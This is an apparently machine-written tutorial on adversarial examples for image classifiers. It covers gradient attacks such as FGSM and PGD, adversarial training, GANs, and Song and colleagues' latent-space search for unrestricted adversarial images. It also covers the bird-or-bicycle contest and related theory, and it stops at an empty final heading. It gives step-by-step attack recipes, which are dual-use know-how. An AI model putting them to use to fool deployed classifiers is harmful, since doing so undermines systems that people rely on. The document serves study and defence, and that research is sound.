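# Unrestricted adversarial examples from generative models, and Defense-GAN as a defence

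## What are adversarial examples and generative models?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although people can easily see what it is. The best-known kind is a photograph with faint pixel changes, such as a picture of a stop sign that a person still recognizes but a model classifies as something else. A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, and then produces new ones of the same sort. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used generative models both to make adversarial examples and to defend against them.

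### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one of k labels. The image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. A neural-network classifier computes a confidence for every label and predicts the label with the highest confidence. The confidences depend on the network's parameters θ, often millions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

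Training needs a measure of error, the loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the true label. It is about 0.01 when that confidence is 99%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter or pixel value increases. In training, the computer repeatedly calculates the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, calculate the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

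Most experiments in this field use one or more of six public image collections:

- MNIST: small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: ten kinds of clothing in the same format as MNIST.
- SVHN: colour photographs of digits from house numbers.
- CelebA: about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels such as gender.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels.
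- ImageNet: more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Perturbations within a budget

The standard attack starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a nearby image x′ that gets a different label. A norm measures how close the two images are by reducing the list of pixel changes, δ = x′ − x, to a single number. The attacker may make any change that satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a fixed limit. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change in the list. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

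If an attack changes three pixels by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.15. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 keeps the ℓ∞ size at 0.1 but raises the ℓ2 size to 2.8, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is also given.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why a tiny change to every pixel can alter the result. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε, choosing up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total shifts by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows as images get larger. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05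 and ε = 0.1 (figures picked for illustration), the total moves by 3.9, enough to turn a score of +2, meaning "a 7" with 88% confidence, into −1.9, meaning "a 3" with 87% confidence. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the changes it makes to the total mostly cancel out.

On a real linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. A change of that size is visible, though people still read the digits without difficulty. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness, and built an attack on that idea, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step:

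x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" reduces it to +1 or −1 for each pixel. Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

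xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the budget if the step leaves it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For MNIST, they ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, starting from a random point inside the budget. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, which they took as a sign that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

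It is only a sign. The loss is not a concave function of the pixels, and Robey (2024) stresses in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, or even one close to it. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget, is therefore an upper limit on how robust the classifier is, because someone may always find a better attack.

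FGSM and PGD as described are white-box attacks, in which the attacker fully knows the model and any defence and can compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, but can train a substitute network, attack that, and send the resulting images to the real target, since adversarial examples often transfer between models. Lack of access still weakens the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened, white-box PGD cut accuracy to 45.8%, while the same kind of attack computed on an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2%.

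### What defences promise

That hardened network came from adversarial training. At each training step the computer attacks the current network with PGD, then adjusts the parameters to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the defender's. The promise is resistance to perturbations within the norm and budget used in training, and it rests on experiment. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was harder. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale (about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1) accuracy fell to the 45.8% already mentioned, and even on untouched images it was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

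A certified defence instead proves that, for a given image, no perturbation within a stated norm and budget can change the classifier's answer. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes this as proving that no adversarial example exists in a particular vicinity of the image. The proof holds against any attack within that vicinity, however clever, but does not cover images outside it.

Neither approach has solved the problem. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training holds up in tests but scales poorly with model size and does not protect against kinds of attack that were absent from training. Randomized smoothing, a leading certification method, adds random noise to the input, but its proofs typically cover only changes so small that an attacker could exceed them without people noticing. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based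 Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) likewise found that defences tend to work against particular attacks and that none handles them all.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the kind of generative model with which most of this work began, the generative adversarial network or GAN. It consists of two networks. The generator G takes a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training collection rather than from the generator. The two play a game:

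min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to better separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, with unlimited capacity, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. In practice, the generator may collapse, mapping many different codes to nearly the same image, so that its images cover only part of the real distribution.

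The generator is differentiable, so we can compute how properties of the image G(z), such as a classifier's loss on it, change with each number in z. Finding the code z for a given image is harder. A standard GAN has no component that maps images to codes, so the code has to be found by search. It may not exist, because many images lie outside the generator's range, which is the set of all images G(z).

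The original game is also delicate to train. If the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, the generator receives almost no useful gradient. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) changed the game's measure to the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. If the two sets of images are pictured as heaps of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is mass times distance moved. It changes smoothly as the generator improves, even when the heaps are far apart. A critic d replaces the discriminator and gives each image a score instead of a probability. Training raises the critic's scores for real images and lowers them for generated ones, while the generator is trained to raise the scores of the images it produces.

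For this to estimate the distance, the critic's score must not change too steeply from one image to the next. The original version enforced that by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range, which the paper itself called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) substituted a gradient penalty, so that the critic minimises

E[d(G(z))] − E[d(x)] + λ · E[(‖∇d(x̃)‖₂ − 1)²]

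where x̃ is a random point on a line between a real and a generated image, and λ sets how heavily steepness away from 1 counts.

None of this lets a user request a particular digit, such as a 7. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, added that control with the AC-GAN. Its generator takes a class label c along with the latent code z and produces an image G(c, z). Its discriminator also predicts the image's class. L_S measures how well the discriminator tells real from generated images, and L_C measures how well it predicts the class. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase L_S + L_C and the generator to increase L_C − L_S, which pushes the generator toward images that pass as real and are easy to classify. Since c sets the class, z controls the remaining variation, such as a digit's slant or thickness.

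A generator given a class label may not produce a recognisable image of that class. Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs on ImageNet, each on ten classes, and a standard classifier assigned the intended class to only 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real images at the same resolution.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, call them the state of the art for image synthesis, and Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes them as the foundation of many text-to-image systems. They learn to undo noise. A single operation adds noise to a clean image x₀ to bring it to any level t: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n, where n is random Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows, so that almost nothing of the picture remains at the last level T. The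 network takes xₜ and t as input and learns to estimate n, with the squared error as its loss; *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likens it to a "noise detective". Subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling gives a guess at the clean image. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) explains how to generate a picture. The computer starts from pure noise at level T, guesses the clean image, blends that guess with the current noisy image and adds a little fresh noise to reach level T − 1. It repeats this down to level 0, settling the broad layout in the early steps and the detail in the late ones.

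### The data manifold

A 28-by-28 grid of random pixel values almost always looks like static rather than a digit. Observations like this motivate the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images occupy a thin, low-dimensional region of the space of all possible images, called the data manifold. A handwritten 3 can vary in slant, width and stroke thickness, but in far fewer ways than its 784 pixels would allow. GANs build in a version of this idea, because if a generator's input code has 100 numbers, the images it can produce form a set of at most 100 dimensions, however many pixels each image has.

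The manifold hypothesis suggests that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie off the manifold, where the classifier had no training data. In the paper that introduced FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data but exposed at points with low probability under the data distribution. But even if images lie near a manifold, the claim that adversarial examples lie off it needs separate evidence.

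### Attack and defence

A generative model captures what ordinary images look like, which makes it useful to both attackers and defenders. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) surveyed both uses before diffusion models became dominant. An attacker can hold the classifier fixed and search for a latent code that produces an image people would call a 3 but the classifier labels as something else. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) did this with an AC-GAN in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. The resulting images need not lie near any existing picture, so no norm budget applies. A defender can place the generative model in front of the classifier and replace each incoming image with a similar one that the model can produce, hoping to remove what made the image adversarial. This defence is called purification, and Defense-GAN is an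 early example.

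## What makes an adversarial example unrestricted?

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people recognise and a classifier mislabels, whether or not it resembles any existing picture. Song and colleagues formally defined both this kind and the older, norm-bounded kind in 2018.

### The two definitions

Let I be the set of all digital images under consideration, and let O be the part of it that holds the legitimate images, meaning those that look realistic to people. The oracle o takes an image in O and returns its true label, one of K. The classifier f returns one of the same K labels for any image in I, static included. T is a set of labelled test images inside O. The norm-bounded adversarial examples are then

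A_p = { x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The chain at the end packs in three conditions: the classifier gets the original x′ right, the change leaves the true label alone, and the classifier gets the changed image x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

A_u = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

Every image in A_p lies in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x). These are the only conditions for belonging to A_u, so A_u contains A_p for any norm and any ε. The reverse does not hold, because a newly drawn 3 that the classifier labels an 8 belongs to A_u even if no test image is near it.

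In norm-bounded work, researchers rarely need to consult the oracle, because they copy the label of x′ to x and assume that the small change has not altered it. An image made from scratch has no x′, so a person has to judge it. Song and colleagues showed each image to five online workers and took the majority vote as o(x). The workers could also click "N/A" for an image that was not legitimate or fitted no class, so their votes determined which images belonged to O as well as their labels.

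### Every mistake counts

The definition of A_u does not require an attacker, so an ordinary test photograph that a classifier gets wrong is already an unrestricted adversarial example. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for a misclassified image. They pointed out that many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes the defended model easier to attack in this way. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is one such model.

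A_u is empty only if the classifier agrees with the oracle on all of O. Robustness in this sense means classifying every legitimate image correctly, which random testing measures poorly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion inputs. An attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random. Adversarial images need not be edited. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs on which ImageNet classifiers of the time scored below 5%.

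Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, dissented in their joint paper, arguing that for security the volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models. The errors that FGSM finds take up zero volume in image space, yet it finds one nearly every time against most undefended models. Two classifiers could therefore have equally large sets A_u but differ greatly in how easy they are to attack.

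### Static, scrawls and stickers

A picture of pure static has no true label, but a classifier will still give it one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated such pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated images at random and kept the one that the classifier assigned to each class with the most confidence. In under 50 generations, the algorithm produced unrecognisable images that an MNIST network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. It worked less well on ImageNet, where the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though the images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%.

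Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images. They lie outside O, where o(x) is undefined, so by Song's definition they are not adversarial examples, even when a classifier labels static as a 3. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead defines its ground-truth function on every input and gives nonsensical ones the extra label 0, so a classifier that has only the ordinary labels mislabels all of them. But when Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to an MNIST network and retrained it, they could still evolve new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

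A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 causes a different problem, because the oracle has to return a single label. If three of five judges say 4 and two say 9, the majority label is 4, and a classifier that answers 9 is counted as wrong even though two judges gave the same answer. If three judges click "N/A" instead, the scrawl drops out of O and no answer to it is wrong. If two say 4, two say 9 and one clicks "N/A", there is no majority. Which images belong to A_u therefore depends partly on the voting rule. Requiring unanimity removes most of these cases, but it also excludes some images that nearly everyone finds clear.

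The oracle labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as a stop sign, since people still see one. But a white sticker on red paint moves the green and blue values of the covered pixels from near 0 to near 1, an ℓ∞ change about thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. If the classifier misreads the sign, the image is in A_u but not in A_p for any ordinary ℓ∞ budget. If the sticker is so large that nobody can tell what the sign is, the image is not in A_u either, although a car that drives past the sign has failed just as badly. Even the unrestricted definition therefore leaves out some of the easiest attacks. Gilmer and colleagues noted that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

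### The case against the norm limit, and the case for it

Song and colleagues argued that an attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign can also manufacture a new one. The new sign could be smaller or use a different font, and the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an existing sign.

Gilmer and colleagues went looking for a real system whose attackers would need changes that nobody can detect, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. The paper sorts attackers by what they may submit:

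- a given input with changes that people cannot detect;
- a given input with any changes that preserve its content;
- any input that looks real;
- any input with the required content;
- anything at all.

Song's attacker is closest to the fourth entry: any 3 will do, provided that it is a 3.

Norms are also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a picture by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change in every norm. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only the background, outside a narrow margin around each digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Raising the limit ε does not fix this, because a limit large enough to allow those changes would also have allowed images of other digits. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random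 angle, found an error after a median of six tries without access to the network's parameters.

The main reason for keeping the limit is that it lets a computer score thousands of attacks without a person labelling each one. Gilmer and colleagues call the norm budget a "label propagation" mechanism because it applies a test image's known label to every image close to it. That label can be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines changes within a budget that alter the oracle's label while the classifier's answer stays the same, so a classifier that appears to resist the attack has misclassified the image.

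A stated limit also makes a defence's claims testable. Carlini and colleagues accept that small perturbations are a poor match for real threats, but they consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails against them will also fail in more realistic settings. They also hold that an attack outside a defence's stated limit does not break the defence, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. Song and colleagues made the same point about the certified classifiers they fooled. Gilmer and colleagues, however, point out that researchers studied small perturbations in the hope that solutions would carry over to other attacks, and that the best solutions seem not to. A norm test can therefore expose a weak classifier, but passing one is little evidence that a classifier will withstand an attacker who ignores the norm.

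The argument has since moved to language models, whose attackers can type whatever they like. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that some limit on changes to an image made sense because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. A harmful reply from a language model is unwanted whatever the input, so there is no natural place to set a limit. They warn that the field has taken on problems that are harder to define and measure while small image perturbations remain largely unsolved, and they recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work. They also present the opposing view that researchers have finally moved from a toy problem to the real one.

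### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018 a group from Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest with no norm limit and set out its rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The task was to tell birds from bicycles, which people do reliably. An image counted only if a panel of at least three human judges agreed unanimously that it definitely showed one and definitely not the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and paintings did not qualify. In the announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) wrote that the organisers would discard ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and images that are not obvious, such as random noise.

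A defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An image x broke the defence if the judges were unanimous and

f(x) ≠ o(x) and f(x) ≠ abstain

Attackers needed only one such image. They would get the model's code and parameters, and could submit new photographs, 3D renderings, edited pictures or the output of a generative model. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required perfect accuracy on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. Outside that set, a model could abstain on any input, including every adversarial one.

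A defence could satisfy these rules even if A_u was not empty. A mistake on a half-hidden bicycle would not have counted, although the image is legitimate, and a model could decline to answer whenever a picture looked unfamiliar. But the contest was far stricter than usual about confident errors, because it allowed none, whereas robust accuracy is a percentage. Half the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days and the other half to attackers. The organisers left the amount to be decided later.

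The warm-up came first and used three fixed attacks: small ℓ∞ changes, small ℓ2 changes, and rotations and shifts of the images. The leaderboard on GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page shows an undefended ImageNet network at 1.6% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on all three attacks. Each model answered on 80% of the images. The 100% score is weaker evidence of unrestricted robustness than it looks, because Brown and colleagues had themselves shown that a trivial defence, which adds random noise to the input and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1, stops both pixel attacks.

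The contest itself seems never to have opened. According to a status note from April 2020, preserved on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking Qin's submission and preparing to launch. The project's code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing as of December 2025. There is no public sign that anyone won the defender's prize.

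### A narrower meaning of "unrestricted"

A 2021 competition on ImageNet also used the word "unrestricted", but its rules differed from those of 2018. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes how entrants were asked to modify photographs that the target models classified correctly until the models failed. There were no competing defenders, and the models could not abstain. In the early stages, a computer scored entries by their success rate, how natural they looked as a collection, and the perceptual distance of each image from its original. The organisers included that distance to stop people from submitting other pictures found online, which the 2018 rules would have allowed. In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether the content had changed, and rated the quality.

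Because the score included image quality, small changes were an advantage. The winning team returned to ℓ∞ perturbations. It tried budgets from 4 to 64 on the 0–255 scale and stopped at the smallest that fooled a separate set of validation models. The team's later paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), has the same aim.

Chen and colleagues described unrestricted attacks as making large, visible modifications. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted adversarial images with human judges, criticises the literature for imprecision and proposes a definition that starts from an original image, preserves its label and requires that people not notice the modification. A stop sign with an obvious sticker does not meet this definition. Neither does an image that a GAN builds from a latent code, because it has no original, although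 this is exactly the kind of image Song and colleagues meant.

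## How does searching a GAN's latent space yield a misclassified image?

In Song and colleagues' latent search, the attacker picks a source class, which people should see in the picture, and a target class, which the classifier should output. For example, the attacker may want a picture of a 3 that the classifier labels an 8. The search starts from a random code that generates a picture of a 3. Gradient descent then changes the code in small steps until the classifier outputs 8, and the attacker hopes that the picture still shows a 3.

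If the generator were ideal, every image G(z, y), where y is the class label, would be a legitimate image of class y, so any code z for which the classifier f predicts a different class would give an unrestricted adversarial example. Real generators sometimes produce an image that doesn't show class y, so a prediction other than y doesn't guarantee an adversarial example.

Song and colleagues trained their AC-GANs on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assumed attackers could get plenty of data. The classifiers under attack were trained only on the training images. The attack is white-box because the gradient must pass through the classifier f to reach the latent code.

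### The loss

The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₀ measures how far f is from giving the target label:

L₀ = −log f(y_target | G(z, y_source))

Here f(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in label y for image x. L₀ is the cross-entropy loss with the target label in place of the true one, so it falls as confidence in the target rises. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as success, L₀ uses the wrong label with the highest current confidence.

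L₁ keeps the code near its random starting point z⁰:

L₁ = (1/d) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

where d is the length of the code. Each number in the code can move by up to ε at no cost, and any movement beyond that adds to the loss. Song and colleagues included L₁ for variety, since without it the search might end at the same image every time for a given class. It should also help to keep the picture recognisable. A random code usually gives a decent 3, so a code close to it probably does too.

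The search can exceed the limit, but doing so adds a penalty to the loss. Against the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the limit ε was 0.1 and the penalty weight λ₁ was 50. Moving every number in the code by 0.2 exceeds the limit by 0.1, which adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the loss. This roughly cancels the 4.6 reduction from raising the target confidence from 1% to nearly 100%. Smaller moves past the limit add less to the loss.

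Wang, He and colleagues (2019) object in *AT-GAN* that the attack is "still constrained by the input noise". Their own definition of an unrestricted adversarial example sets a hard limit on the distance between z and z⁰, while Song's has none. The constraint applies within a single run of the search. Each run starts from a random code rather than an existing picture, so an attacker who finds nothing near one code can draw another.

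L₂ brings in C, the auxiliary classifier that came with the AC-GAN:

L₂ = −log C(y_source | G(z, y_source))

L₂ is low when C still assigns the image to the source class. This term helps only if C and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesised is mostly the case. If the same images fooled both classifiers, L₂ would rise whenever L₀ fell. Wang and colleagues cite the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues to point out that a confident prediction from C doesn't guarantee a realistic image, so people still have to check the results.

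The paper introduces λ₁ and λ₂ as positive weights, but its table of settings gives λ₂ = 0 for all four MNIST attacks. The MNIST loss therefore had no term penalizing an image of a 3 that stopped looking like a 3. Keeping the digit recognizable depended on the generator following its class label and on the code staying near z⁰. For SVHN and CelebA, λ₂ was 100. At that weight, a fall in C's confidence from 99% to 90% adds 9.5 to the loss, about twice the most that the search can reduce L₀ from a starting probability of 1%. No two runs differ only in λ₂, so the experiments do not isolate L₂'s contribution.

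### From a random code to a finished image

Following the equations, the basic attack runs like this:

1. Draw each number in z⁰ from a standard normal distribution and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image G(z, y_source), run f and C on it, and compute L.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to z. For L₀ and L₂ this takes the chain rule: work out how the loss changes with each pixel, multiply by how that pixel changes with each number in the code, and add up over the pixels.
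4. Update the code: z ← z − α · ∂L/∂z, where α is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T updates are complete.
6. If f now gives the target label, return the image. Otherwise go back to step 1 with a new random code.

The equations are a better guide for implementing the attack than the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which has two errors. The pseudocode gives the distance in L₁ as |zᵢ − zᵢ|, which is always zero, so L₁ would have no effect. When the attack succeeds, the last assignment overwrites the image with an empty variable instead of saving the image, so the loop would never end.

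The settings varied a good deal between datasets. These are the ones for the runs without added pixel noise:

| Classifier attacked | λ₁ | λ₂ | ε | α | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 |
| MNIST, two certified networks | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 and 1 | 100 |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 |
| CelebA, target "male" | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 |
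| CelebA, target "female" | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 |

The test in step 6 checks only the output of f, so f classifies every image the attack returns differently from the label given to the generator. The search does not check what people see in these images. Song and colleagues asked paid judges about that afterwards.

The repeated updates and restarts make this search slow. On a single graphics processor, Wang and colleagues needed at least two and a half minutes to make 1,000 MNIST images this way, compared with 1.8 seconds using PGD. The delay doesn't hinder an attacker who needs one image, but it matters to a defender who wants to generate examples throughout training.

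The generator is the bigger constraint. A NeurIPS reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper noted that the experiments used only small, simple datasets and that GANs had trouble with larger, more complex images, so nobody knew whether the attack would work on ImageNet. The ImageNet AC-GANs of 2016 would have been a poor basis for the attack because a standard classifier seldom found the intended class in their images.

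### Adding pixel noise

In a second version of the attack, the search can also adjust the pixels directly. The image becomes

G(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

where τ is an array with one number for each pixel value. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel can change by more than ε_attack. With ε_attack = 0.3, a τ value of 1 changes its pixel by 0.23 and a value of 3 changes it by almost the full 0.3. The search can then move τ freely, without the clipping that PGD needs. It updates z and τ together, dividing the gradient for τ by its own length so that each step has length α however weak the gradient is.

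The resulting images are generally outside the generator's range, since the generator could not have produced the noise. Song and colleagues reasoned that small noise would not change the image's appearance or its true label. That is easy to accept for SVHN and CelebA, where ε_attack was 0.03. On MNIST it was 0.3, which is the full budget of the usual PGD test and enough to turn a black background visibly grey. Adding the noise raised the success rate only on SVHN.

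Ordinary perturbation attacks are a special case of this version. Replace the GAN with a lookup table, so that z is a whole number and G(z, y) is simply the z-th test photograph of class y. Let λ₁ grow without limit, which pins z to the photograph drawn at the start, and set λ₂ to zero. Only τ can still move, and the search becomes

minimise over τ: −log f(y_target | x + ε_attack · tanh(τ))

This is a targeted attack on the photograph x with an ℓ∞ budget of ε_attack. It has the same aim as PGD but differs in how it takes its steps and stays within the budget.

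### Why a small shift in the code can be enough

Song and colleagues explain the attack's success by extending the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues from pixels to codes. Take a classifier with two labels that decides by the sign of a score, and suppose that the score depends on the code roughly linearly:

s(G(z, y)) ≈ w · z + b

Suppose the code has 100 numbers, each weight in w is 0.1 or −0.1, and the score starts at 0.8. The attacker shifts every number in the code by 0.1, in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the label flips. Random shifts of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.1.

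Song and colleagues' formula for the total change is ε times the length of the code, which would be 10 in this example. It omits the size of the weights, which Goodfellow and colleagues included.

Whether the attack succeeds depends on the starting score, and the example's 0.8 is low for an accurate classifier. With these weights and normally distributed codes, w · z has a standard deviation of 1.0, so a classifier that is right on 99% of codes needs b to be about 2.33, which is then the typical score. Lowering every score by 1.0 flips only those between 0 and 1, about 8% of codes. Flipping nearly half of them takes a shift of 0.233 in each number in the code. A success rate of 8% is still enough for an attacker, because the search restarts after every failure and would need about 12 starting codes on average. Longer codes also help the attacker, because the achievable change in the score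 grows in proportion to the code length d, while the spread of the scores grows only as √d. In a code of 400 numbers, the same shift of 0.1 moves the score by two standard deviations.

For pixels, the link between dimension and vulnerability is disputed. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change in score to the score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proved that the vulnerability of common networks before training grows as √d rather than d, where d is now the number of inputs.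 In its experiments, this growth persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation, which penalises networks for being too sensitive to their inputs.

More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compared the same pictures at different resolutions across many architectures and found that higher resolution made adversarial examples easier to construct. They leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible. Tanay and Griffin's objection is weaker for latent codes. The numbers in a code are independent and average zero, so their contributions to a score largely cancel, and the attacker's coordinated shift is larger by comparison. Contributions from pixels can add up instead, because pixel values are never negative and neighbouring pixels tend to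 be similar.

There is also a proof that does without linearity. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, studied codes drawn from a normal distribution and asked how far one has to move a code to change the classifier's answer. If no label covers more than half of the codes, the share of codes within distance η of a different answer is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2)

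For η = 2, that is 83%. Distance is the ℓ2 norm. A typical code of 100 numbers has length 10, so moving a fifth of that length is enough for most codes. This holds for any classifier and any generator.

A change in the classifier's label isn't necessarily an error, because moving the code may turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8. Song's attack in principle prevents this by fixing the class given to the generator. But a good classifier then gives nearly all the codes the same label, so the condition about halves fails. The more general inequality of Fawzi and colleagues still applies. If f mislabels 1% of the codes for 3s, at least another 8% lie within distance 1 of a mislabelled code. Shifting each of 100 numbers by 0.1 moves a code that distance.

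This is the same 8% as in the linear example because, as Fawzi and colleagues show, their bound is exact when the boundary is flat in the latent space. For a given error rate, a linear score is therefore the best case for the defender, and a curved boundary can only bring more codes within reach. The attack does not require f to be nearly linear, but f must misclassify some of the generator's images. The theorem guarantees that a mislabelled code is nearby, but gradient descent may not find it.

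### Whose mistake is it?

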